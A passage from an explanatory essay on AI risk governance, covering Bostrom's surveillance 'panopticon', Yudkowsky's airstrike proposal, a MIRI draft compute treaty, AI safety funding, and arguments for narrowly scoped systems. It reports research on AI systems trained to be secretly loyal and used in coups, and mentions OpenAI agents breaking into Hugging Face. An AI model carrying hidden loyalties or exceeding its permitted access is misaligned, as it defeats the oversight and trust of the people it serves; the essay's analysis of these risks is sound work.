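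His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very varied motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He describes four types of vulnerability:

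- Type 1: individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, as with the glass-and-battery bomb.
- Type 2a: a few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it, for instance if whichever country launched its nuclear weapons first would escape retaliation.
- Type 2b: a great many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as in a much worse version of global warming.
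- Type 0: a technology carries a hidden risk, and people devastate civilisation by accident.

Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a possible Type 2a vulnerability, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a more reckless competitor.

### The high-tech panopticon

Type 1 is the hardest to police. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might use a city-destroying weapon whatever the penalty. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If police caught 99% of them, the other 80 would still destroy 80 cities. If one attack could kill everyone, police would have to catch every attacker.

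He therefore imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers. If an AI system detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines monitor the officers.

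Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would take less than 1% of world GDP. The $140 is an illustration, not a forecast. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, it comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, which is slightly over 1% of world output at market exchange rates and under 1% after adjusting for price differences between countries.

He concludes that his analysis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. He gives no overall verdict and doesn't recommend building this system. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

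Still, the paper leans toward surveillance. Bostrom says almost nothing about its drawbacks, on the grounds that people already know them. He also argues that governments may have to prepare early, since a panopticon would take years to build and a black ball might come with only days of warning. He considers building the system and leaving it on standby, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He admits that this could make oppression more likely, but says the risk might be worth accepting.

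In a forum discussion of the working paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a reader predicted that journalists would report the panopticon as a policy recommendation, and they did. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, an article reposted to an Extropian mailing list, called the paper "a chilling set of proposals" and misreported the annual cost as the price of a tag. Even a critic within effective altruism wrote of Bostrom's "plan" in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, but conceded the point when a reader objected.

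Other effective altruists have disputed the argument itself. Brewer (2022) writes in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance is not currently a good idea. Her point about motives is weaker against Bostrom's worst case, in which one person would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Air strikes on data centres

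Yudkowsky wrote in Time on 29 March 2023 that an open letter's recent proposal for a six-month pause in training the largest models was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computer clusters, track every AI chip sold, and set a limit on training that would fall as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

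He added that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is a fair summary of his priorities, because he also ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. But some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. Two days later he explained that he meant conventional strikes, even if a nuclear power threatened to retaliate, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

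A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum discussion of the article, pointed out that the strikes could hit countries that had never signed any agreement. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be extraordinary and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

### The draft agreement of 2025

In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published a detailed version of the treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It limits training by the number of arithmetical operations a run uses:

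| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |

The ban would cover models as large as some that companies already build. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. People could keep using existing models but could not train them much further.

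To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. An undeclared cluster of this size could therefore train a model at the lower threshold in a week, but would need two years to reach the upper threshold and break the ban.

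American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the code in writing for training runs between the thresholds. Governments would track new chips from the factory and deny them to countries that stayed out of the agreement. The coalition would respond to violators first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the project. The MIRI researchers do not mention air strikes in their summary of enforcement, but they leave room for measures beyond sanctions.

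Earlier proposals also relied on computing limits. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drew on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and proposed that member states review their limit at least once a year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, found that they generally set lower thresholds than legislation does.

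### Rule by experts or by a world government

According to Torres's Aeon essay "Against longtermism", Bostrom wants people to seriously consider a system that watches everyone on Earth. Critics on the left fear that a self-selected group will claim power on behalf of future people, who cannot vote or contradict it. New Humanist complained in 2024 that longtermist ideas were reaching the highest levels of government while the public knew little about them.

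Torres's best evidence is a 2023 tweet by Yudkowsky. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to keep the species going, so that humanity might still reach the stars. This puts future people first, but his article in Time argues from the deaths of people now alive, including his partner's young daughter. Someone who counts only living people could accept a 1% risk of a nuclear war that killed half of humanity, if it cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. So the disagreement is about whether AI is that dangerous and whether the strikes would work.

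Torres once went further than Bostrom. In a 2018 book chapter, they suggested that the only plausible way to escape such dangers might be a world government run by a friendly superintelligence. Torres has since rejected this way of thinking, and their earlier view doesn't invalidate their later criticism.

On the right, Marc Andreessen wrote in "Why AI Will Save the World" that stopping the spread of AI would take a world government controlling every computer, and that the oppression would leave no society worth protecting. Peter Thiel told the New York Times in 2025 that people's default answer to existential risks is a single world government, which for AI might have to record every keystroke. He thought such a government could be worse than the danger. Thiel is an unlikely defender of privacy, since he co-founded Palantir, whose software helps governments analyse data about people, but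 Bostrom's paper gives him some support. It says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one dominant superpower to impose a solution on everyone else.

### Four tests

A proposal is authoritarian to the extent that people cannot remove those who decide, everyone is watched rather than only those doing something dangerous, no independent body hears appeals, and the powers never expire. For comparison, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft. These developers must report serious incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety plan. The law protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation,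 but nobody needs permission under the law to train a model.

| | High-tech panopticon | MIRI draft | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Not specified | The US and China, each with a veto | An elected legislature |
| Who is watched? | Everyone | Owners of large clusters, chip factories and some AI researchers | Developers of the largest models |
| What appeal exists? | None described | A dispute process for governments | The courts |
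| Does it end? | Only if the vulnerability closes | When AI is judged safe, perhaps after decades | If the legislature repeals it |

The panopticon does badly on every test. Bostrom suggests that using it might require permission from several independent bodies. This would make abuse harder, but anyone the system wrongly flagged would still need a court to hear their case.

The MIRI draft is much better on the question of who is watched, but its weakest point is who makes the decisions. The two governments on its council represent only about a fifth of the world's population, and Chinese citizens cannot vote theirs out. The council may add members, but a Brazilian company could lose access to chips through decisions that no Brazilian helped to make. This is rule by great powers rather than the rule by philosophers that Torres fears, and much of the nuclear order already works this way. The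 training rules also let either inspector refuse a training run, and they give the company no right of appeal. A court or tribunal could hear appeals without weakening the limits.

The draft sets no fixed end date for the halt. The conditions it suggests for lifting the halt include a research field with years of success at making AI safe and a consensus that the field's methods work. These conditions are sensible, but the officials who judge them might have their own reasons to keep the restrictions. If the halt instead expired unless governments renewed it, those who wanted to keep it would have to justify it, but a single government could end it by refusing to renew.

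### Inspecting machines and watching people

The MIRI researchers reply that states already accept similar controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency has over 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world, and the United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Inspectors have also confirmed the destruction of most declared chemical weapons factories. These measures did not turn the countries involved into dictatorships. The researchers acknowledge that such controls have not always succeeded. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the non-proliferation treaty, and North Korea signed it but later withdrew.

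Supporters of a treaty can also say that it restricts data centres rather than people. This is largely true of the rules on chips. Almost no individuals own 16 H100s, and companies would still own their chips, though some would have to use them remotely.

The MIRI researchers' draft treaty also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. The researchers cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take about 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and 16 chips could train it in a week. Governments would check compliance with the research ban through interviews, informers and intelligence work, aimed at the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

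A research ban restricts what people may study and publish, and democracies have found such bans hard to enforce. In 1979 the US government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

If a ban on AI research proved leaky in the same way, a Type 2a problem among a few large developers could become a Type 1 problem involving anyone with a good computer. The MIRI researchers write that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable, and they want to act early so it never becomes necessary. Andreessen's warning exaggerates what their treaty would initially require, but it describes what a government might be tempted to do if the treaty began to fail.

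### Enforcing Torres's own moratorium

Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and asks how anyone could enforce it without threatening military intervention. Yudkowsky had similarly written that laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that people who propose them should admit what that involves.

Torres could answer that a government can use courts and police to close companies within its borders. That would stop those companies from exploiting workers or releasing untested products there, which are among the harms Torres cares about most. But it would not stop superintelligence from being built elsewhere. The MIRI researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A moratorium meant to prevent extinction therefore has to constrain countries that don't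 want it, through export controls, sanctions or military force. Brennan is right that Torres needs to address this, though military force is only the last of those options.

Brennan also defends Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war, arguing that governments have weighed that risk against other aims since 1945. NATO countries, for example, armed Ukraine even though this might have provoked Russia. Accepting some nuclear risk is therefore not unique to these movements. But those governments were responding to an invasion that had already happened, whereas a coalition that bombed a data centre would be acting on a prediction about what its owners might build.

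### Preventing a seizure of power

The MIRI researchers concede that governments could abuse their system, but they argue that continuing on the current path is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument should worry critics on both the left and the right, although it assumes that such a superintelligence is possible.

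Other AI safety researchers study this danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that someone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, but that sufficiently capable AI systems could replace them. The systems might be openly loyal to the head of a state or company, or their makers might have trained them to be secretly loyal to someone. A small group might also keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan a coup. Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules against AI assistance with coups, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the best systems so that no small group has a decisive advantage.

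Their work shows that some people in AI safety take the fear of rule by a tiny elite as seriously as Torres does. It also exposes a weakness in the MIRI draft, which lists a globally monitored project to develop AI among the possible conditions for ending the halt. If that project were the only one allowed, whoever controlled it would have the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues warn about.

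## Open Philanthropy and the influence of wealthy donors

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Gebru and Torres list Moskovitz among the TESCREAL bundle's rich supporters. If researchers fear superintelligence mainly because people like him pay them to study it, their warnings deserve less weight. Checking this requires knowing how much the donors gave and what the researchers believed before they received the money.

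### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants in 2015. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and in 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. By about 2023 it had given roughly $336 million to AI safety, or 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given to all causes.

The OpenAI grant gave Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a seat on OpenAI's board. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later left to found Anthropic, and Karnofsky gave up his seat in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at the Georgetown think tank, joined the board that year. In 2023 she voted to dismiss Sam Altman.

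Giving has since risen steeply. Alexander Berger reports in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, not counting policy work and training. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, Coefficient's public grants for AI safety totaled about $400 million in 2025, out of more than $1 billion for all causes. On these figures, AI's share of giving has grown from about an eighth to almost two-fifths, and the total since 2015 is at least $700 million.

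Much of the rest helps people and animals alive today. The largest grant of 2024 paid for clean drinking water, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*. Coefficient Giving (2025) also lists trials of a malaria vaccine, better conditions for farm animals and campaigns to build more housing. For 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, about half of what it expects to give this year. It calls the increase a one-off, but a donor who thought that only the far future mattered would have little reason to make it.

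The table gives the bulletin's rough estimates of donations to AI safety.

| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Others | About $30 million | About $50 million |

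Coefficient supplied a little over 70% of the 2025 total. Its figure for 2026 looks too high. Coefficient expects to give about $2 billion in all and has promised half of that to GiveWell's charities, so a billion for AI would leave nothing for farm animals or housing. The table also excludes what AI companies and governments spend on safety research.

### Thiel, Tallinn, Buterin and FTX

Peter Thiel was an important early donor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, giving it more than a million dollars starting in the mid-2000s, when Yudkowsky already thought that superintelligence could be deadly. Thiel later turned against the enterprise. According to the Washington Post, he said in 2025 lectures on the Antichrist that in this century the Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples. Their disagreement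 is some evidence that Thiel's money did not buy Yudkowsky's opinions.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, was persuaded by them, and began giving money afterwards. He pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which in 2025 recommended grants to 89 organisations, with 86% of the money going to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. His priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, but he also invested in Anthropic, one of the companies he would like to slow down, leading its first large funding round in 2021.

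The largest single gift came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth $665 million on paper, more than Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in total by then. Buterin favours speeding up technologies that protect people, such as better defences against hackers and epidemics, and his views do not fully match either Yudkowsky's or Andreessen's.

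Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. In its first public update, the fund said it planned "bold and decisive tests" of new ways to give money away, including regranting, in which it gives individuals a budget to award to others. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's board and advisers resigned and warned that it probably could not honour most of its grants, as Fortune (2022) reported. Open Philanthropy invited the affected grantees to apply to it instead, so the collapse did not provide a clear test of whether people stop believing in AI risk when they lose funding.

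### What "tens of billions" counts

Gebru and Torres estimate that the TESCREAL bundle has tens of billions of dollars behind it. Donations to AI safety are far smaller. Coefficient has given about $7 billion since 2014, mostly to other causes. The total reaches tens of billions only if it includes investment in AI companies, such as the roughly $13 billion Microsoft committed to OpenAI, or fortunes that their owners have promised but not yet given.

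Torres has used a 2021 estimate by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. More than a third of this was the wealth of FTX's founders, most of which disappeared in 2022.

Investment belongs in an account of the race to build AGI because it pays for the chips. DAIR introduces Gebru and Torres's paper by citing such spending, including the $7 trillion that Altman reportedly wanted. But investors may simply want a profit, and they spend far more than donors do. FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic shares, roughly fifteen times what its charity gave to AI safety. Even a single funder, Tallinn, has paid both to build AI and to restrain it.

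### Careers, forecasts, papers and prizes

A donor can shape a field by making some questions easier to work on than others, without telling anyone what to conclude. In 2025 Coefficient made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety. A student who wants to study how a model might deceive its developers can find a stipend and a supervisor far more easily than one who wants to study the people who label its data.

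Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues analysed the AI safety community's own writing and institutions in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in April 2024 in the same issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper. "Epistemic culture" is the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's term for the habits and arrangements through which a field decides what it knows. Ahmed and her colleagues identified four places where the community's ideas develop and spread: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They found that recruitment and research reinforce each other. People learn the ideas from the same institutions that later publish their work, and then take those ideas into companies, universities and government.

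For many people, the first step into AI safety is career advice. 80,000 Hours, whose largest donor is Open Philanthropy, has long ranked AI among the most important problems a graduate can work on. Open Philanthropy also funds the next steps with smaller grants. It gave $22,450 to AI Safety Hungary for seminars, career guidance and fellowships, and spent about $7.5 million on its AI fellowship for doctoral students between 2019 and 2022. In 2019 it also gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that began with five fellows and now takes about a hundred at a time.

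Open Philanthropy's use of forecasts carried a risk of circularity. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, published a long report that put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. Open Philanthropy used such estimates to decide what to fund and also funded other forecasters, so a mistake could have passed from one report to the next without anyone outside noticing. Events did provide a check, though. Berger, who was sceptical of the AI programme for years, now writes that colleagues who expected AGI soon predicted recent progress much better than he did.

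Researchers also publish many of their results on forums or as unreviewed papers, so their first readers often share their assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related complaint that by building their own institutions, these researchers avoided academia's faults but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

Donors have sometimes offered prizes for arguments against their own views. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would substantially change its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest of the same kind in 2023. A critic could have won by arguing that the risk was tiny, but it would have been harder to win by arguing that "AGI" is too muddled a concept to assign a probability, which is closer to Gebru's view.

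The study shows how ideas spread, but not that they spread further than their merits deserve. Climate scientists also have fellowships, forecasts and prizes, and Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine comparable communities in depth, so their evidence cannot establish that AI safety is unusually closed. The notes to the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* make the stronger claim that the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". Supporting that claim would require showing that the urgency grew when the evidence did not.

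### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in Washington. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows worked in federal departments, congressional committees and the offices of senators helping to write AI rules. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Critics told Politico that the fellows could draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms to speculative ones. They also said that a licensing system for advanced AI might protect OpenAI and Anthropic, with which Open Philanthropy's leaders had ties.

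Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon said its purpose was to bring technical expertise into a government that lacked it. Neither reply fully answers the concern, because a funder that chooses the organisation has less need to choose the people. However, Politico documented access but not its effects. Showing that any bill had changed would require comparing offices with and without fellows.

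That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were also paying for AI fellows in Congress, through a scientific society. A lawmaker who stopped using Horizon fellows might have got more of her advice from people the industry paid. The better remedy is for Congress to pay its own experts.

### Which came first

Several leading figures in AI safety held their views before any large donor appeared. In a textbook he co-wrote in 1995, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked what would happen if AI succeeded, and Open Philanthropy first funded his Berkeley centre in 2016. In such cases the money cannot have caused the beliefs, though it did help the people who held them hire staff.

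Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the clearest case of someone who came to worry about AI by another route. If anything, his employer, Google, had a financial interest in his not worrying. He resigned in May 2023 after deciding that digital minds might learn better than brains do, partly because thousands of copies of one model can share what each has learned. He had previously thought that machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away.

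His fellow prizewinner Yoshua Bengio also dates his change of mind to 2023, after he had used ChatGPT and thought about his grandson's future, but Open Philanthropy had given his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for safety research in 2017. It seems unlikely that a grant took six years to persuade him, but it may have kept people nearby who were making the argument when ChatGPT came out. In 2025, after two years of warning about AI in public, he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI, with money from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, among others.

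Some grantees disagree with Open Philanthropy. Its newsletter has described Arvind Narayanan as a grantee. He co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about false claims made for AI, and has argued that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Open Philanthropy also denies having an institutional view on AI and says its staff and grantees often disagree. This shows that dissent is possible, but judging whether it is equally well funded would require knowing what share of the money goes to people who think the risk is small.

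The donors can still stop funding a line of work when they lose interest in it. In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, withdrew from several areas, including research on whether digital minds could suffer and parts of the rationalist community. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone lost the foundation's support, criticised the decision openly and did not become less worried about AI. By 2026 Moskovitz was among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that Habryka had announced, so the criticism did not permanently end Moskovitz's support for his work. A young researcher with one small grant and no reputation may reasonably be more cautious about criticising a funder.

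### Telling selection from persuasion

A donor can make a belief more common in a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young researchers think AI could cause human extinction. A donor gives fellowships to 100 of the 200, all of whom stay in research, while half of the other 900 leave for better-paid jobs, whatever their views. Believers now make up 150 of the 550 remaining researchers, so their share has risen from 20% to about 27%. This effect is called selection. It differs from persuasion, in which people come to believe in the danger because of the fellowship, through gratitude, the company they keep or fear of losing the next grant.

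Donors who choose researchers who already agree with them inflate the share who agree, but this doesn't change how good each researcher's reasons are. If donors instead persuaded researchers to agree, those reasons are suspect unless better evidence changed the researchers' minds.

MATS reports that over 80% of its former fellows now work full-time in AI safety. This cannot separate the two explanations, because people apply to MATS when they already want such a job. But MATS admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, so each cohort of a hundred leaves well over a thousand rejected people for comparison. Researchers could:

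1. ask every applicant, before the decision, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and what evidence would change their mind
2. ask the same people again two and five years later, including the ones who left the field
3. compare those who were barely admitted with those who barely missed, since the two groups should have started out almost alike

If both groups' views changed equally, the programme mostly selects people for their existing views. If the admitted fellows' worry grew much more than the other group's, the programme persuades people, and the researchers would then have to find out whether the lectures or the need to earn a living changed the fellows' minds. What people write after their funding ends would also be useful evidence. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on extinction risk, a final "exit grant" of $1.87 million, enough for about a year.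 The centre has continued to give the same warnings with other donors' money. This is some evidence against persuasion, though one organisation with a public position to protect is a poor sample.

The same test should apply to critics. Gebru's institute opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford Foundation and other donors. She had lost her job at Google over her opinions a year earlier, so it is unreasonable to attribute them to Ford.

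### Shares in the companies under study

The next large donors may be owners of part of the AI industry. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, held by the OpenAI Foundation and by Anthropic's founders and staff. If they gave away 10% of this a year, they would give $37 billion annually. Berger uses a similar figure in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, his interview with Smith (2026).

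The political theorist Rob Reich is doubtful. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a debate with Berger in Asterisk, he says that even wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year. At 1.5%, the same $370 billion would yield about $5.6 billion a year, still roughly ten times what all the donors in the table gave to AI safety in 2025, though much of it would go to other causes.

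Reich's deeper objection is that big philanthropy turns private wealth into public influence, so people should scrutinise it and not just be grateful. Berger replies that a rich person's giving is not different in kind from anyone else's, and that it can help people whom voters and markets neglect, such as children who need a malaria vaccine. His reply works better for the vaccine than for AI policy, because a family can refuse a vaccine, while an AI law that donors helped to write applies to everyone.

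TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* identifies a more immediate problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called in Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had received $36.6 million from Coefficient the previous November, mostly from a Facebook fortune. If the next grant comes from Anthropic shares, Redwood could end up investigating Anthropic, on which its donors' wealth depends, or Anthropic's main rival. And if AI shares collapsed after an accident, the budget for investigating accidents would shrink when it was most needed.

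Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Yet a donor with Anthropic shares has a financial reason to prefer mild findings about Anthropic. Critics of AI safety usually make the opposite complaint, that donors reward alarm. They could answer that alarm also attracts investors, because a technology powerful enough to end the world sounds valuable. Investigators could protect themselves from both pressures by taking long grants that no donor can cancel, and by listing their donors and any shares those donors hold at the front of every report.

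## The proposal to give up AGI for well-scoped systems

Gebru and Torres recommend well-scoped systems, which would do jobs such as detecting a crop disease or translating a particular language (Globaia's examples). They prefer these systems for an engineering reason that could be right even if everything they say about eugenics were wrong.

### Why a safety test needs a stated use

In outline, they argue:

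1. Engineers can show that a system is safe only for stated uses and conditions.
2. An AGI would do any task in any conditions.
3. No set of tests can therefore show that an AGI is safe.
4. People should not build a system that nobody can show to be safe.

Safety engineers widely accept the first step. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, write that every safety case should describe where the system will operate and under what constraints. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of an automated car that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe in a city or a storm. Regulators likewise certify particular aircraft designs and have no test for aircraft in general.

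Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from alignment. A car that takes its passengers where they want to go does what its makers intended, but to be safe it must also avoid hitting anyone on the way. She thinks AI developers confuse safety with alignment when they treat a model that follows human values as safe.

The second step depends on the definition of AGI. The step holds for one definition that Gebru and Torres quote, "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". It holds less well for the one in OpenAI's charter, because "most economically valuable work" covers a large but finite set of jobs.

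Even if both steps hold, they establish only that nobody can show an AGI to be safe. Gebru and Torres go further in a passage that Jaiswal quotes, calling today's systems "unscoped and thus unsafe". A bridge that nobody has inspected may be sound, but engineers keep traffic off it until the builder proves that it will hold. Under the fourth step, AI companies would likewise have to prove that their systems are safe.

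### A retinal scanner and a general assistant

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. Its makers had specified which patients it was for, which camera clinics had to use and how severe the damage had to be. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it at ten ordinary clinics and compared its answers with those of expert graders. To pass, it had to detect the damage in more than 85% of the patients who had it and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others.

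The analysis covered 819 patients. The program detected the damage in 173 of the 198 who had it (87%) and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the 621 who did not (90%). A doctor can use these figures to interpret a patient's result. The program ruled out damage in 581 patients, but 25 of them had it, so about one in 23 negative results was wrong.

A doctor can also see when the trial's figures no longer apply. About a quarter of the patients in the trial had the damage, and 27% of the program's warnings were false alarms. In a clinic where only 5% of patients had it, about 70% of an equally accurate program's warnings would be false alarms.

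| | Retinal scanner | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Photographs from one type of camera, of adults with diabetes | Any text, image or file, from anyone |
| Failure | Missing the damage, or reporting it in a healthy eye | Different for every use, from a wrong dose to an invented court case |
| Test set | Patients like those who will use it | Requests that the developer thought of |
| What a pass means | Known error rates for such patients | A good score on those requests |

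Suppose a company tests its assistant on 3,000 requests and gets no dangerous answers. If the requests are a random sample of what users ask, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous. An assistant that handles a billion requests a day could still give almost a million dangerous answers. And if users start asking for something new, or the company connects the assistant to users' email, the sample no longer represents what the assistant does.

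Giving a system a stated use does not guarantee that it will work. When Google tried its retinal scanner in Thai clinics, nurses often had to take the photographs in poor light, and the program rejected about a fifth of them. But the program had a standard for acceptable photographs, so the nurses at least knew that it had failed, whereas a general assistant may sound equally confident whether or not it can handle a question.

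Gebru and Torres use the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta released in November 2022 to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and do many other tasks. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense. A narrower purpose might not have prevented this, since a program that invents facts also summarises papers badly, but Meta's testers would have known what to test.

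### The north-star paper

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, make a broader case that doesn't rely on the history of eugenics. The sixteen authors include all three who wrote *Unsocial Intelligence*, the paper on the values hidden in definitions of AGI. They describe six "traps" that they think the pursuit of AGI makes worse:

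- Illusion of consensus: researchers use one word for different goals and don't notice that they disagree.
- Supercharging bad science: vague goals produce claims that nobody can refute. One team described a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a choice about what is worth doing as a purely technical one.
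- Goal lottery: luck or money decides which goal wins. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because suitable computer chips happened to be available.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalised exclusion: the people a system affects, and experts in other fields, have little say in its goals.

Generality debt is the closest to the testing argument. The name comes from "technical debt", the extra work programmers create for later when they take shortcuts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in AI research, including the variety of a system's tasks, the variety of its data and its ability to handle problems unlike those in its training. A model could become more general in one sense but not another, so a company's promise of "more general" AI is unclear unless the company says which meaning it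 intends.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. They also consider the objection that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better, for example with Google DeepMind's proposed levels of AGI, which are modelled on the levels of driving automation. They admit they can't rule out a definition that avoids the traps, but argue that a single unifying goal would still crowd out others, and that the term is now too hyped for careful definitions to fix.

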